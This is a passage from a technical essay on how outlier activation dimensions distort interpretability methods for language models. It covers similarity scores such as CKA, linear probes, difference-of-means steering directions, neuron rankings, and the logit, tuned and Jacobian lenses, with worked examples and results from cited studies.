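The order of scaling and clipping also matters. *Back into Plato's Cave* scales vectors to length 1 and then clips them. If one coordinate is 2,500 and the others are around 0.5, scaling first shrinks the others to about 0.0002, and clipping afterward does not restore them. Clipping first avoids this by reducing the large coordinate before scaling.

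Clipping is especially useful when researchers average hidden states over a text, as *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* does with captions. If the average includes a first token with a massive activation of 2,500, the averaged value in that dimension is about 250 for a 10-token caption and 50 for a 50-token caption. Averaging therefore turns a spike on a few tokens into a high-variance dimension that reflects caption length. Leaving out a few captions would not help, because all of them have the outlier.

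The table shows the results of these methods on the two examples with spikes and on the earlier example of two representations that share only one high-variance coordinate out of 100. All values are approximate and assume 1,000 inputs, Euclidean distances and k = 10. The CKA scores are corrected for chance similarity, as explained below.

| Method | Same inputs spike, rest unrelated | Different inputs spike, rest identical | One shared high-variance coordinate | Score for unrelated data |
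|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0 |
| CKA without spiking inputs | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0 |
| CKA after clipping | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0 |
| QSI | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.5 |
| Mutual nearest neighbors | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

All four alternatives handle the spikes well. QSI still gives a high score in the third example, as rank correlation did in RSA, because its guarantee covers outliers on a few inputs, not a coordinate that varies widely across all inputs. Neighbor overlap does better there because an input's nearest neighbors have similar values in the large coordinate, so the other coordinates determine which inputs are nearest.

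### Chance similarity and debiased CKA

The CKA of 0.09 that remained in the first example after removing the spiking inputs has a different cause. Standard CKA is above zero even for unrelated data, and it rises as the number of coordinates grows relative to the number of inputs. This happens because CKA includes each input's dot product with itself, which is always positive. In high dimensions, these products are much larger than the dot products between different inputs, so any two tables of dot products look alike.

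Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for random data. When both representations have P coordinates and there are N inputs, it simplifies to

CKA ≈ P/(P + N + 1).

Unrelated random data with 4,096 coordinates would score about 0.80 with 1,000 inputs, 0.29 with 10,000 and 0.04 with 100,000. Debiased CKA sets each input's dot product with itself to zero and adjusts the remaining terms so that unrelated data score zero on average. In Murphy and colleagues' tests on random tables, the debiased score stayed near zero at every width tested, from 10 to 250,000 columns.

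They also compared two image networks with brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures. Shuffling the recordings so they no longer matched the pictures barely changed standard CKA. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled recordings and slightly positive for the matched ones, so most of the standard score was unrelated to the pictures.

Debiasing does not stop a few inputs from dominating the similarity score. Both studies of block structure used a debiased estimate, and the blocks still appeared. If only one input has a spike, debiasing removes the largest term, because that term is the input's dot product with itself. But if two inputs spike in the same direction, their dot product is just as large, and debiasing keeps it.

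Removing an outlier makes debiasing more necessary, as standardization did in the earlier example with 100 components. The participation ratio D predicts the size of this effect better than P does, because the variance in real data is not spread evenly across all coordinates. When PC1 holds 97% of the variance, D is only about 1.06, and chance similarity with 1,000 inputs is about 0.001. If removing PC1 raises D to 500, chance similarity rises to about 0.33.

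Chance similarity also affects the debate over whether models are converging. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* calibrated each score against scores for randomly re-paired inputs. After calibration, the rise in CKA with model size largely disappeared, but the rise in neighbor overlap remained. *From Plato to Aristotle* replies that the calibration may have removed the CKA trend because it used the highest score over all pairs of layers, and the chance level of that maximum grows with the effective number of dimensions. With fixed layers and the clipping and scaling described above, calibrated CKA still rose with language model size.

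## Linear probes and the scale of their inputs

A similarity score weights each coordinate by its size or variance. A linear probe learns its own weights, so in principle it can compensate for an outlier. The probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label, such as whether a verb is in the past tense, from a model's hidden state h. It computes the score

w·h + b = Σ wᵢhᵢ + b

and predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. High accuracy on new examples shows that a weighted sum of the coordinates can recover the label. Many researchers also treat the weight vector w as the direction that represents the concept.

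### When rescaling has no effect

If we divide coordinate i by its standard deviation σᵢ, multiplying the probe's weight wᵢ by σᵢ gives every input the same score as before. Subtracting a mean changes all scores by the same amount, and adjusting the bias b can cancel the change. Standardization therefore doesn't change which sets of predictions a linear probe can make, and a probe that reaches the lowest possible training loss makes the same predictions with or without it.

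This argument assumes that the loss has a single best solution. With more coordinates than examples, a probe can usually separate the training classes perfectly in many ways. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual logistic loss then has no minimum, because larger weights always lower it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) notes that such a probe approaches the maximum-margin direction as its weight penalty shrinks to zero. That direction puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Distance depends on the scale of the inputs, so with few examples even an almost unpenalized probe depends on that scale.

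### Penalties and early stopping

Most probes include a penalty on large weights. Ridge regression minimizes the squared error plus λΣwᵢ². If the coordinates are centered and uncorrelated, and there are n examples, each weight is

wᵢ = (least-squares weight) × nσᵢ² / (nσᵢ² + λ).

With 1,000 examples and λ = 1,000, a coordinate with a standard deviation of 1 keeps half of its least-squares weight. A coordinate with a standard deviation of 100 keeps 99.99%, and one with a standard deviation of 0.01 keeps only 0.01%. A large coordinate needs only a small weight to affect the score, so the penalty barely shrinks that weight, but it shrinks the weights of small coordinates much more. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) standardizes for this reason, although it wrongly describes high-variance dimensions as dominating the penalty.

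An outlier dimension unrelated to the label does little harm to a ridge probe. The probe gives it weight only because of chance correlations, which with 1,000 examples add noise of about 3% of the label's standard deviation, regardless of the outlier's size. The greater risk is that the ridge penalty shrinks the weights on dimensions that predict the label but have small values.

The same penalty can also shrink a probe's weights heavily in one model and barely at all in another. Sadeghi and Becker found that the average within-class variance per coordinate was about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B. With λ/n = 1, a coordinate of average variance would keep 1% of its weight in Llama and more than 99.9% in Gemma. They therefore set the penalty as a multiple of each model's average variance. An outlier can distort that average, so the median variance would be a safer reference.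 If one of 4,096 coordinates holds 97% of the variance, the average is about 33 times the variance of an ordinary coordinate, and setting λ/n to that average leaves ordinary coordinates about 3% of their weight.

Stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect to a penalty. For least squares with uncorrelated coordinates and a learning rate η, a weight that starts at zero has covered this fraction of the distance to its final value after t steps:

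1 − (1 − ησᵢ²)ᵗ.

Training diverges unless the learning rate η is below 2/σ², where σ is the largest standard deviation of any coordinate. If σ is 100, a learning rate of 0.0001 brings that coordinate's weight to its final value in one step. At the same rate, the weight on a coordinate with a standard deviation of 1 moves only 10% of the way to its final value after 1,000 steps and 63% after 10,000, so a probe that stops training early relies mainly on the outlier.

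Other optimizers reduce this problem without removing it. Adam changes all weights by roughly equal amounts, but the same change still affects the score 100 times as much when the coordinate is 100 times as large. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) uses L-BFGS, which accounts for the curvature of the loss, and still calls standardization essential. Without it, the paper argues, large hidden states would dominate the optimizer's steps, and accuracy would reflect scale more than available information. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) adds that coordinate variances can differ greatly from layer to layer, which makes comparisons between layers less reliable. It also notes that most earlier studies trained probes on raw activations.

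### PCA before probing

Some researchers reduce hidden states to their leading principal components before training a probe. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) keeps enough components to explain 95% of the variance, which took 97 to 184 components in its data. In the middle layer of GPT-2, where the first component explains 97% of the variance, the same rule would keep only that component, giving the probe a single number per token. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) standardizes the hidden states first, which prevents one large coordinate from dominating the components.

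Li and Subramani provide evidence of how much the 95% rule could discard. They trained two kinds of probe at every layer of 25 models, including BERT, GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1. One was a ridge classifier with λ = 0.01, and the other was a neural network with 64 hidden units and early stopping. The probes predicted a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and its lexeme, the dictionary word behind it ("walk" for "walked"). The table gives the ridge probe's accuracy on English words at the middle layer.

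| Model | Coordinates | Components for 90% of variance | Inflection accuracy | Lexeme accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 1 | 97.1% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 1 | 95.9% | 61.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 1 | 97.4% | 86.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4,096 | 2,279 | 95.9% | 75.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 2,051 | 97.4% | 79.6% |

Extreme concentration of variance made no clear difference to inflection accuracy. The scale argument predicts this, because the penalty was tiny. With 30,000 training words, for example, λ = 0.01 would halve a coordinate's weight only if its standard deviation were about 0.0006. The dataset has eight categories of English inflection, and one number per word is unlikely to separate them with 96% accuracy. Most of the information about inflection in the first three models therefore probably lies in the last 10% of the variance, which a PCA step with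 a 90% threshold would delete.

The early-stopped network was sometimes much less accurate than the ridge probe. For German lexemes in the last layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, it scored 29% and the ridge probe 57%. The small hidden layer, the early stopping and the unscaled inputs could each have lowered its accuracy. The ridge probe did better on the same hidden states, so the network's low score does not mean that the information was missing.

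### Difference-of-means directions

The simplest probe needs no training and scores each hidden state h by v·h, where v = μ₁ − μ₀ is the difference between the average hidden states of the two classes. Researchers also use v for steering, adding a multiple of it to the hidden state to change the model's output. The subtraction cancels any offset the two classes share, but it doesn't correct for a coordinate's high variance. If a coordinate becomes 100 times as large, its entry in v and its value in h both grow 100-fold, so its term in the score grows 10,000-fold.

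Suppose hidden states have 767 ordinary coordinates with a standard deviation of 1, and the two classes differ by 0.2 in each of them. One more coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 and no connection to the label. With 100 examples per class, chance alone typically makes the class averages of this outlier differ by about 14. That difference is its entry in v, and the other 767 entries have a combined length of only about 7. On new examples, the outlier's contribution to the probe's score has a standard deviation of about 1,400, while the average scores of the two classes differ by about 31, so accuracy is barely above 50%. Without the outlier, or after standardization, it would be about 99%.

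*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) uses a difference-of-means probe to detect answers that a model conceals. It standardizes the probe's inputs on the grounds that a few very large dimensions make such a probe fragile.

The outlier also distorts the cosine between two directions. In the example, the directions for two unrelated concepts would have a cosine of about 0.8 or −0.8 if the outlier's chance difference were 14 in both. A high cosine between two concept directions is therefore weak evidence that a model represents the concepts similarly, unless it persists after standardization. A low cosine can also be misleading. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) proves that the cosine between two vectors approaches 0 if a different coordinate grows very large in each.

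Reading a concept and steering with it may require different directions. Sadeghi and Becker built a series of directions

w = (C + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀),

where C is the covariance within classes and I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects strongly for uneven variance, while a very large one leaves the plain difference of means. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, and compared steering directions at strengths that disturbed predictions on unrelated text equally.

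Probing worked best when λ was near the average variance. A random example with the concept then scored higher than one without it 96 to 98% of the time, compared with 60 to 89% for the plain difference of means. Steering worked best with directions closer to the plain difference. For truthfulness, the direction at λ equal to the average variance changed the model's answers only 21 to 64% as much as the difference of means did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well, but Sadeghi and Becker attribute this largely to a mismatch between the texts they used for probing and for steering. Because they corrected for the full covariance, the results do not isolate the effect of outlier coordinates, but the results suggest that a correction that improves a probe can make it worse for steering.

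To convert a probe's weights from standardized to raw coordinates, each weight must be divided by its coordinate's standard deviation σᵢ, as Gao and colleagues do, whereas each component of a shift of the hidden state must be multiplied by σᵢ. For a coordinate with a standard deviation of 100, the two conversions differ by a factor of 10,000.

A mean offset can reappear if the subtraction uses unequal weights. Li and Subramani built steering vectors by subtracting λ times the average of the other classes' means from a class's own mean, with λ from 1 to 100. The shared offset cancels only at λ = 1, and at λ = 5 the vector contains −4 times it. Their abstract reports weaker steering in layers with concentrated variance, but their appendix reports success rates of 98 to 100% at all depths for most models. The exception was DeBERTa-v3-Large, whose variance is not concentrated. They judged success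 by the probe's prediction, not the model's output, so neither statement shows how the models would respond.

### Ranking neurons by weight

Some studies use probes to find the individual coordinates, or neurons, that matter most for a label. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) trains probes with an elastic-net penalty, which penalizes both the squares and the absolute values of the weights, so its rankings also depend on each neuron's scale.

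The next table shows three uncorrelated coordinates that predict a label equally well. The ridge weights again assume 1,000 examples and λ = 1,000. All weights are relative to the middle coordinate's least-squares weight, and all differences of means are relative to the middle coordinate's difference.

| Standard deviation | Least-squares weight | Ridge weight | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
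| 0.01 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 |

Ranking coordinates by least-squares weight puts the smallest coordinate first, while ranking them by difference of means puts the largest first. Ridge regression gives the most weight to coordinates whose standard deviation is near √(λ/n), which is 1 here. After standardization, all three methods would rank the coordinates equally.

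Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared three rankings of neurons in two multilingual models, M-BERT and XLM-R, across nine languages and 13 grammatical attributes such as tense and gender. The first ranking was based on the absolute weights of a linear probe. The second, Gaussian, came from adding neurons one at a time according to how much they helped a probe that assumes normally distributed values. The third, which they call Probeless, was based on the raw difference between class means.

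Antverg and Belinkov identified two pitfalls in using probes to rank neurons. The first is that studies often judge a ranking by the accuracy of the probe that produced it, which depends on the quality of both the ranking and the probe. In some settings, one type of probe did better with a random or even reversed ranking than the other type did with its own best ranking. The second pitfall is assuming that a model uses whatever information a probe can find. To test whether it does, they changed the top-ranked neurons and checked whether the model's predicted word changed only in the chosen attribute, such as from "makes" to "made".

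Setting neurons to zero was ineffective, and in most settings about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 made no difference to the output. Moving neurons toward the other class's mean worked better. For Spanish gender in layer 2 of M-BERT, moving 50 neurons chosen by Probeless produced the intended change in 37% of cases. Moving 50 neurons chosen by the linear ranking did so in 29% of cases, and moving 80 chosen by the Gaussian ranking did so in 25%. Probeless was also best in most other M-BERT settings, but in XLM-R the linear ranking did about as well.

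Antverg and Belinkov concluded that Probeless tends to select neurons that the model uses. But their test favors Probeless, because they shifted each neuron's value in proportion to its difference of means, the same quantity Probeless uses to rank neurons. Probeless therefore makes the largest total change to the hidden state for a given number of neurons. It also caused more unintended errors, as a larger change would. It would be fairer to compare the methods at equal disturbance, as Sadeghi and Becker did.

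Scale may also explain part of the overlap that Antverg and Belinkov found between languages. For grammatical number, Spanish and French shared 70 of their top 100 Probeless neurons in layer 7 of M-BERT, where chance would give 13. In XLM-R, every pair of settings overlapped at least as much as chance would predict, even for different attributes. Antverg and Belinkov suggest that some neurons encode several attributes. But Probeless ranks neurons by raw differences of means, which would also favor the same high-variance neurons for any attribute. Dividing these differences by each neuron's standard deviation would show how much overlap remains.

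### Tests with and without standardization

Many recent studies standardize probe inputs, but there are few direct tests of whether this changes the results. *Representation of syntax in LLMs* (2026) comes closest. It trained probes to recover the grammatical links between words from the distances between their hidden states. At the best layer, probes recovered 77.6% of links from raw states and 77.4% from layer-normalized ones. The gap exceeded 1.5 percentage points only in the deepest layers, where raw states grow sharply in magnitude. But layer normalization rescales each token's hidden state rather than each coordinate across tokens, so this test does not show what standardization would do.

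Gao and colleagues compared several probes on six language models and six datasets. Averaged over layers, their own method, a logistic probe with standardized inputs and a tuned ridge penalty, was 7.15 percentage points more accurate than the raw difference of means. Without tuning, the standardized probe was about 3.6 points more accurate. At each method's best layer, the untuned probe's advantage was only about 0.9 points. Standardization is one of several differences between these methods, so its contribution remains unknown.

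They also measured how stable each direction was when they left out 20% of the examples, using the average absolute cosine between repeated estimates. The raw difference of means was more stable on average than their own probe. This is not necessarily an advantage, because a direction dominated by one outlier coordinate would score close to 1 even if it predicted nothing.

Activation scale also affects how much noise a probe tolerates. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) found that activations in OLMo-2 1B grow about eightfold from early to late layers, so the same amount of noise is relatively smaller in late layers. After the researchers rescaled each layer to the same overall size, noise tolerance still differed about twofold between layers. They do not interpret this remaining difference as real robustness, because rescaling a whole layer leaves its variance as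 uneven as before.

### Scale or confounding

An outlier dimension can confound a probe even when scale has no effect. Suppose every true statement in a dataset ends with a full stop, no false statement does, and the probe is trained on the last token's activations. If the model has a massive activation at full stops, that coordinate predicts the label perfectly without representing truth. Standardization does not remove this confound, because a coordinate's correlation with the label does not depend on its scale.

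Position and punctuation, which outlier coordinates often track, are likely confounders, as is word frequency. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that outlier dimensions track token frequency and that those in the last layer push predictions toward frequent tokens. An outlier may also carry real information about the label, since researchers have built working classifiers on a single outlier dimension.

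The table lists checks that help separate the two problems.

| Check | If scale is the problem | If an outlier is a confounder |
|---|---|---|
| Standardize and retrain | Accuracy or direction changes | Accuracy stays high |
| Delete the outlier coordinates and retrain | Accuracy may rise | Accuracy falls, unless other coordinates carry the same cue |
| Compare only tokens with the same position, punctuation and frequency | The problem remains | Accuracy falls toward chance |
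| Predict the label from position, punctuation and frequency alone | Accuracy is near chance | Accuracy is high |

*Refit the Probe* (2026) reports accuracy separately for each position. It also removes the probe's direction from the hidden states and compares the damage with that from removing random directions of similar variance, since removing any high-variance direction might be harmful. It recommends then retraining the probe, because other directions may still encode the label.

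A common control is to give each word a random label and subtract the accuracy on those labels from the accuracy on the real ones. Li and Subramani use this control to detect memorization, and their inflection probes scored about 0.4 to 0.6 on it. The control does not detect confounding by position, which would raise accuracy on the real labels but not on the random ones.

Careful data collection can prevent some confounding before training. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* uses simulated street scenes that differ only in the concept being probed, such as whether a pedestrian is present. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) instead plants an irrelevant topic in the data and measures the cosine between the steering vector and the topic's direction. Planting the irrelevant signal in a high-variance coordinate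 would extend this test to outlier dimensions.

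## Reading intermediate layers with the logit lens

The logit lens applies the model's final normalization and output matrix directly to an intermediate hidden state, skipping the remaining layers, to show which next token the model would predict from that state. The normalization divides by the length of the whole hidden state, so one very large coordinate changes how the lens decodes all the others. A linear probe can learn a small weight for an outlier coordinate, but the logit lens has nothing to train and so cannot make this adjustment.

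### One outlier, step by step

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive it from the model's full computation. If h is the hidden state at some layer, the model's output is

logits = Norm(h + all later updates) W,

where W is the output (or unembedding) matrix, with one column for each token in the vocabulary. A logit is a token's score, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The logit lens sets the later updates to zero:

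LogitLens(h) = Norm(h) W.

In a model with RMSNorm, the logit of token v is then

Σ gᵢ hᵢ Wᵢᵥ / r, with r = √(Σ hᵢ² / d),

where gᵢ is the gain, a learned scale for coordinate i.

Suppose h has 4,096 coordinates, one equal to 2,000 and the rest of size 1. Without the outlier, r would be 1. With it, r is about 31, so normalization shrinks each ordinary coordinate to 0.03 and the outlier to 64. The outlier then adds 64 times its row of W to the logits, which pushes the prediction toward the same tokens whatever the text. The logit differences due to the ordinary coordinates also shrink 31-fold, which flattens the decoded distribution.

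The table shows both effects for a vocabulary of three tokens. The ordinary coordinates alone would give tokens A, B and C logits of 4, 2 and 0. The outlier's row of W is 0 for A and B, and 0.06 for C except in the second line of the table.

| Hidden state | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outlier | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| Outlier with weight 0 for all tokens | 35.5% | 33.3% | 31.2% |
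| Outlier with gain 1 | 2.3% | 2.2% | 95.5% |
| Outlier with gain 0.005 | 35.3% | 33.1% | 31.6% |

Flattening is much more severe with a realistic vocabulary. If one token leads 49,999 others by 12 logits, it has a probability of about 76%. If the logits shrink 31-fold, its probability falls to 0.003%, although it still ranks first. Flattening therefore affects studies that report the probability or entropy of a logit lens readout, but not those that report only the top token. The push can also change the top token.

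An outlier R times as large as the ordinary coordinates divides their contribution to the logits by about √(1 + R²/d), where d is the number of coordinates. When d is 4,096, an outlier 10 times the ordinary size barely reduces this contribution, and one 64 times the ordinary size reduces it by about 30%. At the first token of LLaMA2-7B, where the largest activation is about 13,000 times the median, the reduction would be roughly 200-fold.

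The form of the outlier determines which readouts go wrong. A mean offset pushes the readout toward the same tokens at every position and flattens it by about the same amount. A high-variance dimension can push toward one set of tokens when it is positive and another when it is negative, and it flattens some readouts more than others. A massive activation ruins the readout only at the few positions where it occurs.

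### What the learned gains can hide

The model divides by r before multiplying each coordinate by its gain, so the gains don't affect r. A small gain on the outlier can therefore remove the push but not the flattening. In the last line of the table, a gain of 0.005 reduces the outlier from 64 to 0.32. That is still ten times the size of an ordinary coordinate, but it is small compared with the combined effect of the other 4,095 coordinates. The probabilities stay almost as flat as before because r hasn't changed.

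Some trained models have gains like this. Qiu, Huang and colleagues studied coordinates that are large on nearly all tokens in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026). In a 24-billion-parameter model that they trained, most gains were close to 1, but the gain on the outlier coordinate fell as low as 0.004. They interpret such outliers as a way for the model to rescale the other coordinates, since the gain removes most of the outlier's own contribution. They also found such outliers in Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS, so flattening in current models may not be limited to the first token.

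Gains can also have the opposite effect. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that outlier dimensions in the last layer of several models act like a constant term that raises the logits of frequent tokens. The other dimensions have to offset this when a rarer word should come next. Of 52 unusually large weights in the models' final LayerNorms, 16 were on outlier dimensions, as were 20 of 39 unusually large biases, and in those cases the final normalization strengthens the outlier dimensions' effect.

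The final normalization's gains may work well at the last layer without suppressing outliers at intermediate layers, because training fits the gains to the hidden states that arrive at the last layer. If late blocks cancel an outlier before that point, training need not make the gain for that coordinate small, and a logit lens applied earlier would show the outlier's full effect on the logits.

Flattening also occurs when language models run normally. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied "entropy neurons" in the last feed-forward block of models including GPT-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. These neurons write long vectors in directions that the output matrix maps close to zero. To find out how these vectors affect the output, they set each neuron to its average value, once letting the final normalization adjust and once holding its divisor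 fixed.

In GPT-2 Small, fixing the divisor removed a substantial part, and sometimes most, of six entropy neurons' effect on the model's loss, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. The entropy neurons therefore work mainly by lengthening the hidden state, which lowers the model's confidence but rarely changes its top prediction. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) supports this account. Versions of GPT-2 fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm still contain these neurons, but they have almost no effect on confidence.

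Training tunes the length of the hidden state at the last layer, but at an earlier layer the length may mostly reflect an outlier that later blocks will cancel. A flat logit lens readout in the middle of a network is therefore weak evidence that the model has not yet converged on a prediction.

### Where the logit lens fails

The logit lens worked reasonably well in nostalgebraist's original tests on GPT-2, where its predictions moved fairly steadily toward the final answer. A year later, he found that it extracted little from GPT-Neo, a family of open models similar to GPT-3. Including the last transformer layer in the lens helped only partly. In an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues found no interpretable predictions before layer 21, even when the lens included the last layer.

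They found similar problems in BLOOM and OPT-125M, where the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token and not a plausible next word. The residual stream probably causes this more than outliers do, since early hidden states still contain much of the input token's embedding.

They also measured the lens's systematic bias. For each layer, they averaged the lens's predicted distributions over a large body of text, did the same for the model's final output, and computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two averages, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero if they are identical. The divergence was about 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By comparison, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they used, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by only 0.0068 bits.

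Belrose and colleagues describe this as a bias toward some vocabulary items, which is what a fixed push would cause. But extreme flattening could produce a similar number. A flat distribution over GPT-Neo's roughly 50,000 tokens has an entropy of 15.6 bits, so if the entropy of the model's average output is 11 bits, the divergence between them is 4.6 bits. The size of the bias therefore does not show which effect is responsible, or whether an outlier caused either one.

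### Outliers and drift in Pythia

The direct evidence on outliers comes from Pythia 12B. Belrose and colleagues compared its layers by the cosine similarity between the covariance matrices of their hidden states, treating each matrix as a long list of numbers. Two outlier dimensions appear at layer 4 and dominate the comparison from that layer on.

Like CKA, this score gives each direction a weight that grows with the square of its variance. Suppose 4,094 coordinates have a variance of 1 in every layer, and two more have a variance of 1 in early layers and 1,000 in late layers. An early and a late layer then have a similarity of only 0.07, although 4,094 of their 4,096 coordinates have the same variance in both.

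When Belrose and colleagues removed the two outlier dimensions, the covariance matrices no longer changed abruptly at layer 4. Instead, they became gradually less similar as the distance between layers grew, a pattern they call representational drift. The covariance at the final layer often differed sharply from that of the layers before it, which matters because the logit lens decodes every hidden state as if it came from the final layer.

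Outliers are therefore one of several causes of the mismatch. Even without outliers, a lens could misread an early layer, because the model may represent the same information along different directions there. The Pythia comparison does not measure how much of the logit lens's error comes from each cause, and the bias of 4 to 5 bits comes from a different model. A more direct test would replace only the outlier coordinates with their average final-layer values and decode again. The resulting drop in bias or KL divergence would be the part due to outliers.

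### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues proposed a correction for both problems. The tuned lens applies a learned affine map, a matrix A plus a constant vector b, before the usual decoding:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Ah + b).

They trained a separate A and b for each layer, leaving the model itself unchanged, to minimize

E[KL(final output ‖ TunedLens(h))],

where E is the average over tokens in a corpus. The target is the model's own prediction and not the word that actually comes next, so the lens has no incentive to learn facts about language that the model doesn't know. Each A started as the identity matrix, which makes the untrained lens a logit lens. Training took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens.

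The map acts before the normalization, so it can correct both the flattening and the push. In the example with an outlier of 2,000, setting that coordinate of b to −2,000 would bring r back to about 1. For a high-variance dimension, A can instead multiply the coordinate by a small number on every token.

Massive activations are harder to correct because every token gets the same A and b. Subtracting 2,000 would fix the first token but create an outlier of −2,000 on all the others. Shrinking the coordinate with A avoids this, but it also shrinks any useful variation the coordinate has on other tokens. Because few tokens in a long text are affected, fixing them would barely lower the average training loss, so readouts could improve on average while remaining poor at the first position.

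The tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens in GPT-Neo-2.7B. It also had lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, in all the Pythia models and in GPT-NeoX-20B. These results do not show how much of the improvement came from handling outliers, because A and b also correct drift, and the constant b can supply the average of the updates that the logit lens leaves out.

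Belrose and colleagues tested how specific each lens was to its layer by applying lenses trained on one layer of Pythia 12B to other layers. Prediction loss rose only modestly between neighboring layers. Across all pairs of layers, the increase tended to be larger when their covariance matrices were less similar (rank correlation of −0.78 between loss increase and similarity). Moving a lens from a layer with the two outlier dimensions to one without them raised loss more than moving it the other way.

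A mean offset alone would not clearly produce this asymmetry, because a lens that subtracts 2,000 from a coordinate near zero creates an outlier as large as the one that a lens trained without outliers would leave in place. A lens trained with outliers may also use them as a constant input for adjusting other coordinates, and this adjustment disappears when the outliers do. Depth is another possible explanation. In Pythia 12B, only the first few layers lack outliers, so a lens trained with outliers was also trained on later layers, where predictions are usually more confident. It may make confident but wrong predictions when applied to an early layer, whereas a lens trained on an early layer is likely to make cautious predictions at any layer.

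### Steering and the last-layer anomaly

Researchers do not always need a better prediction of the model's output. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) used the logit lens to choose which layer to steer with a difference-of-means vector. He gave models prompts with one-word answers, such as "Paris is the capital of", and recorded how often the lens's top token was correct at each layer. He then tested whether steering worked best at the layer where this accuracy was highest.

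In several models, the logit lens became much less accurate at the last layer. On geography prompts in Qwen2.5-1.5B, its accuracy there was 0.2%, compared with 57.6% for a tuned lens. Billa concluded that the drop was an artifact of a mismatch in layer normalization. The tuned lens did not remove the drop in Gemma-2-2B, and Billa suggested that Gemma's last layer represents information differently.

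A drop at the last layer is odd, however, because the lens skips no updates there, so its prediction should be the same as the model's. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) checked this for every prompt and found an exact match. But in Billa's results for Gemma-2-2B, the model answers 65.7% of arithmetic prompts correctly, while the lens at the last layer scores only 57.3%. For geography, the figures are 60.1% and 28.0%.

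The cause could be code that normalizes the last hidden state twice. *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (2026) notes that version 5 of transformers, a widely used software library, returns this state with the final normalization already applied. Normalizing it again applies each coordinate's gain a second time. A tuned lens could learn to undo the extra gain, which would fit the result in Qwen but not explain the one in Gemma. It is uncertain whether this happened in Billa's experiments, but comparing the last-layer readout with the model's output would detect it.

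Billa also compared the two lenses as guides for choosing which layer of Gemma-2-2B to steer. The table shows the steering effect at the layer chosen with each lens, as a share of the best effect found by trying all 26 layers.

| Type of prompt | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Analogy | 100% | 8% |
| Arithmetic | 100% | −2% |
| Sequence | 100% | 47% |
| Opposites, plurals and tenses | 99.7% | 88% |
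| Geography | 0.1% | 100% |

The logit lens failed only on geography, where it chose the anomalous last layer. With that layer excluded, it found the best layer there too. Billa argues that this is because a steering vector reaches the output through the model's own normalization and output matrix, which the logit lens also applies, rather than through a learned correction like the tuned lens's. The tuned lens may instead detect early signs of an answer before later blocks have computed it, at a depth where steering does not work.

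This is weaker evidence for the logit lens than it appears from the table. Always steering at layer 24, the second-to-last, would have achieved at least 79% of the best effect for each of the five types. The analogy vector came from only three prompts with the target answer, and the vector for opposites, plurals and tenses came from only four.

Billa did not examine outlier dimensions, and his accuracy measure uses only the top token, so it would not detect flattening. But one of his results limits how much outliers could explain. In Gemma-2-2B, the logit lens never gave the correct answer in layers 0 to 15, although a small trained network could often recover it from the same hidden states. With the tuned lens, correct answers first appeared only two to five layers earlier. The tuned lens applies an affine map, which can remove a mean offset or shrink a high-variance dimension, so most of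 the remaining delay probably has another cause.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, took a different approach to drift. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates how a small change in a hidden state would affect the final hidden states, both at the same token and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of these effects, with one entry for each pair of coordinates. Averaging it over tokens and 1,000 prompts gives one matrix J per layer, and the lens is

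J-lens(h) = softmax(Norm(Jh) W).

Setting J to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. The J-lens has no constant term. It measures how changing h affects the output, whereas the tuned lens learns whatever in h best predicts the output.

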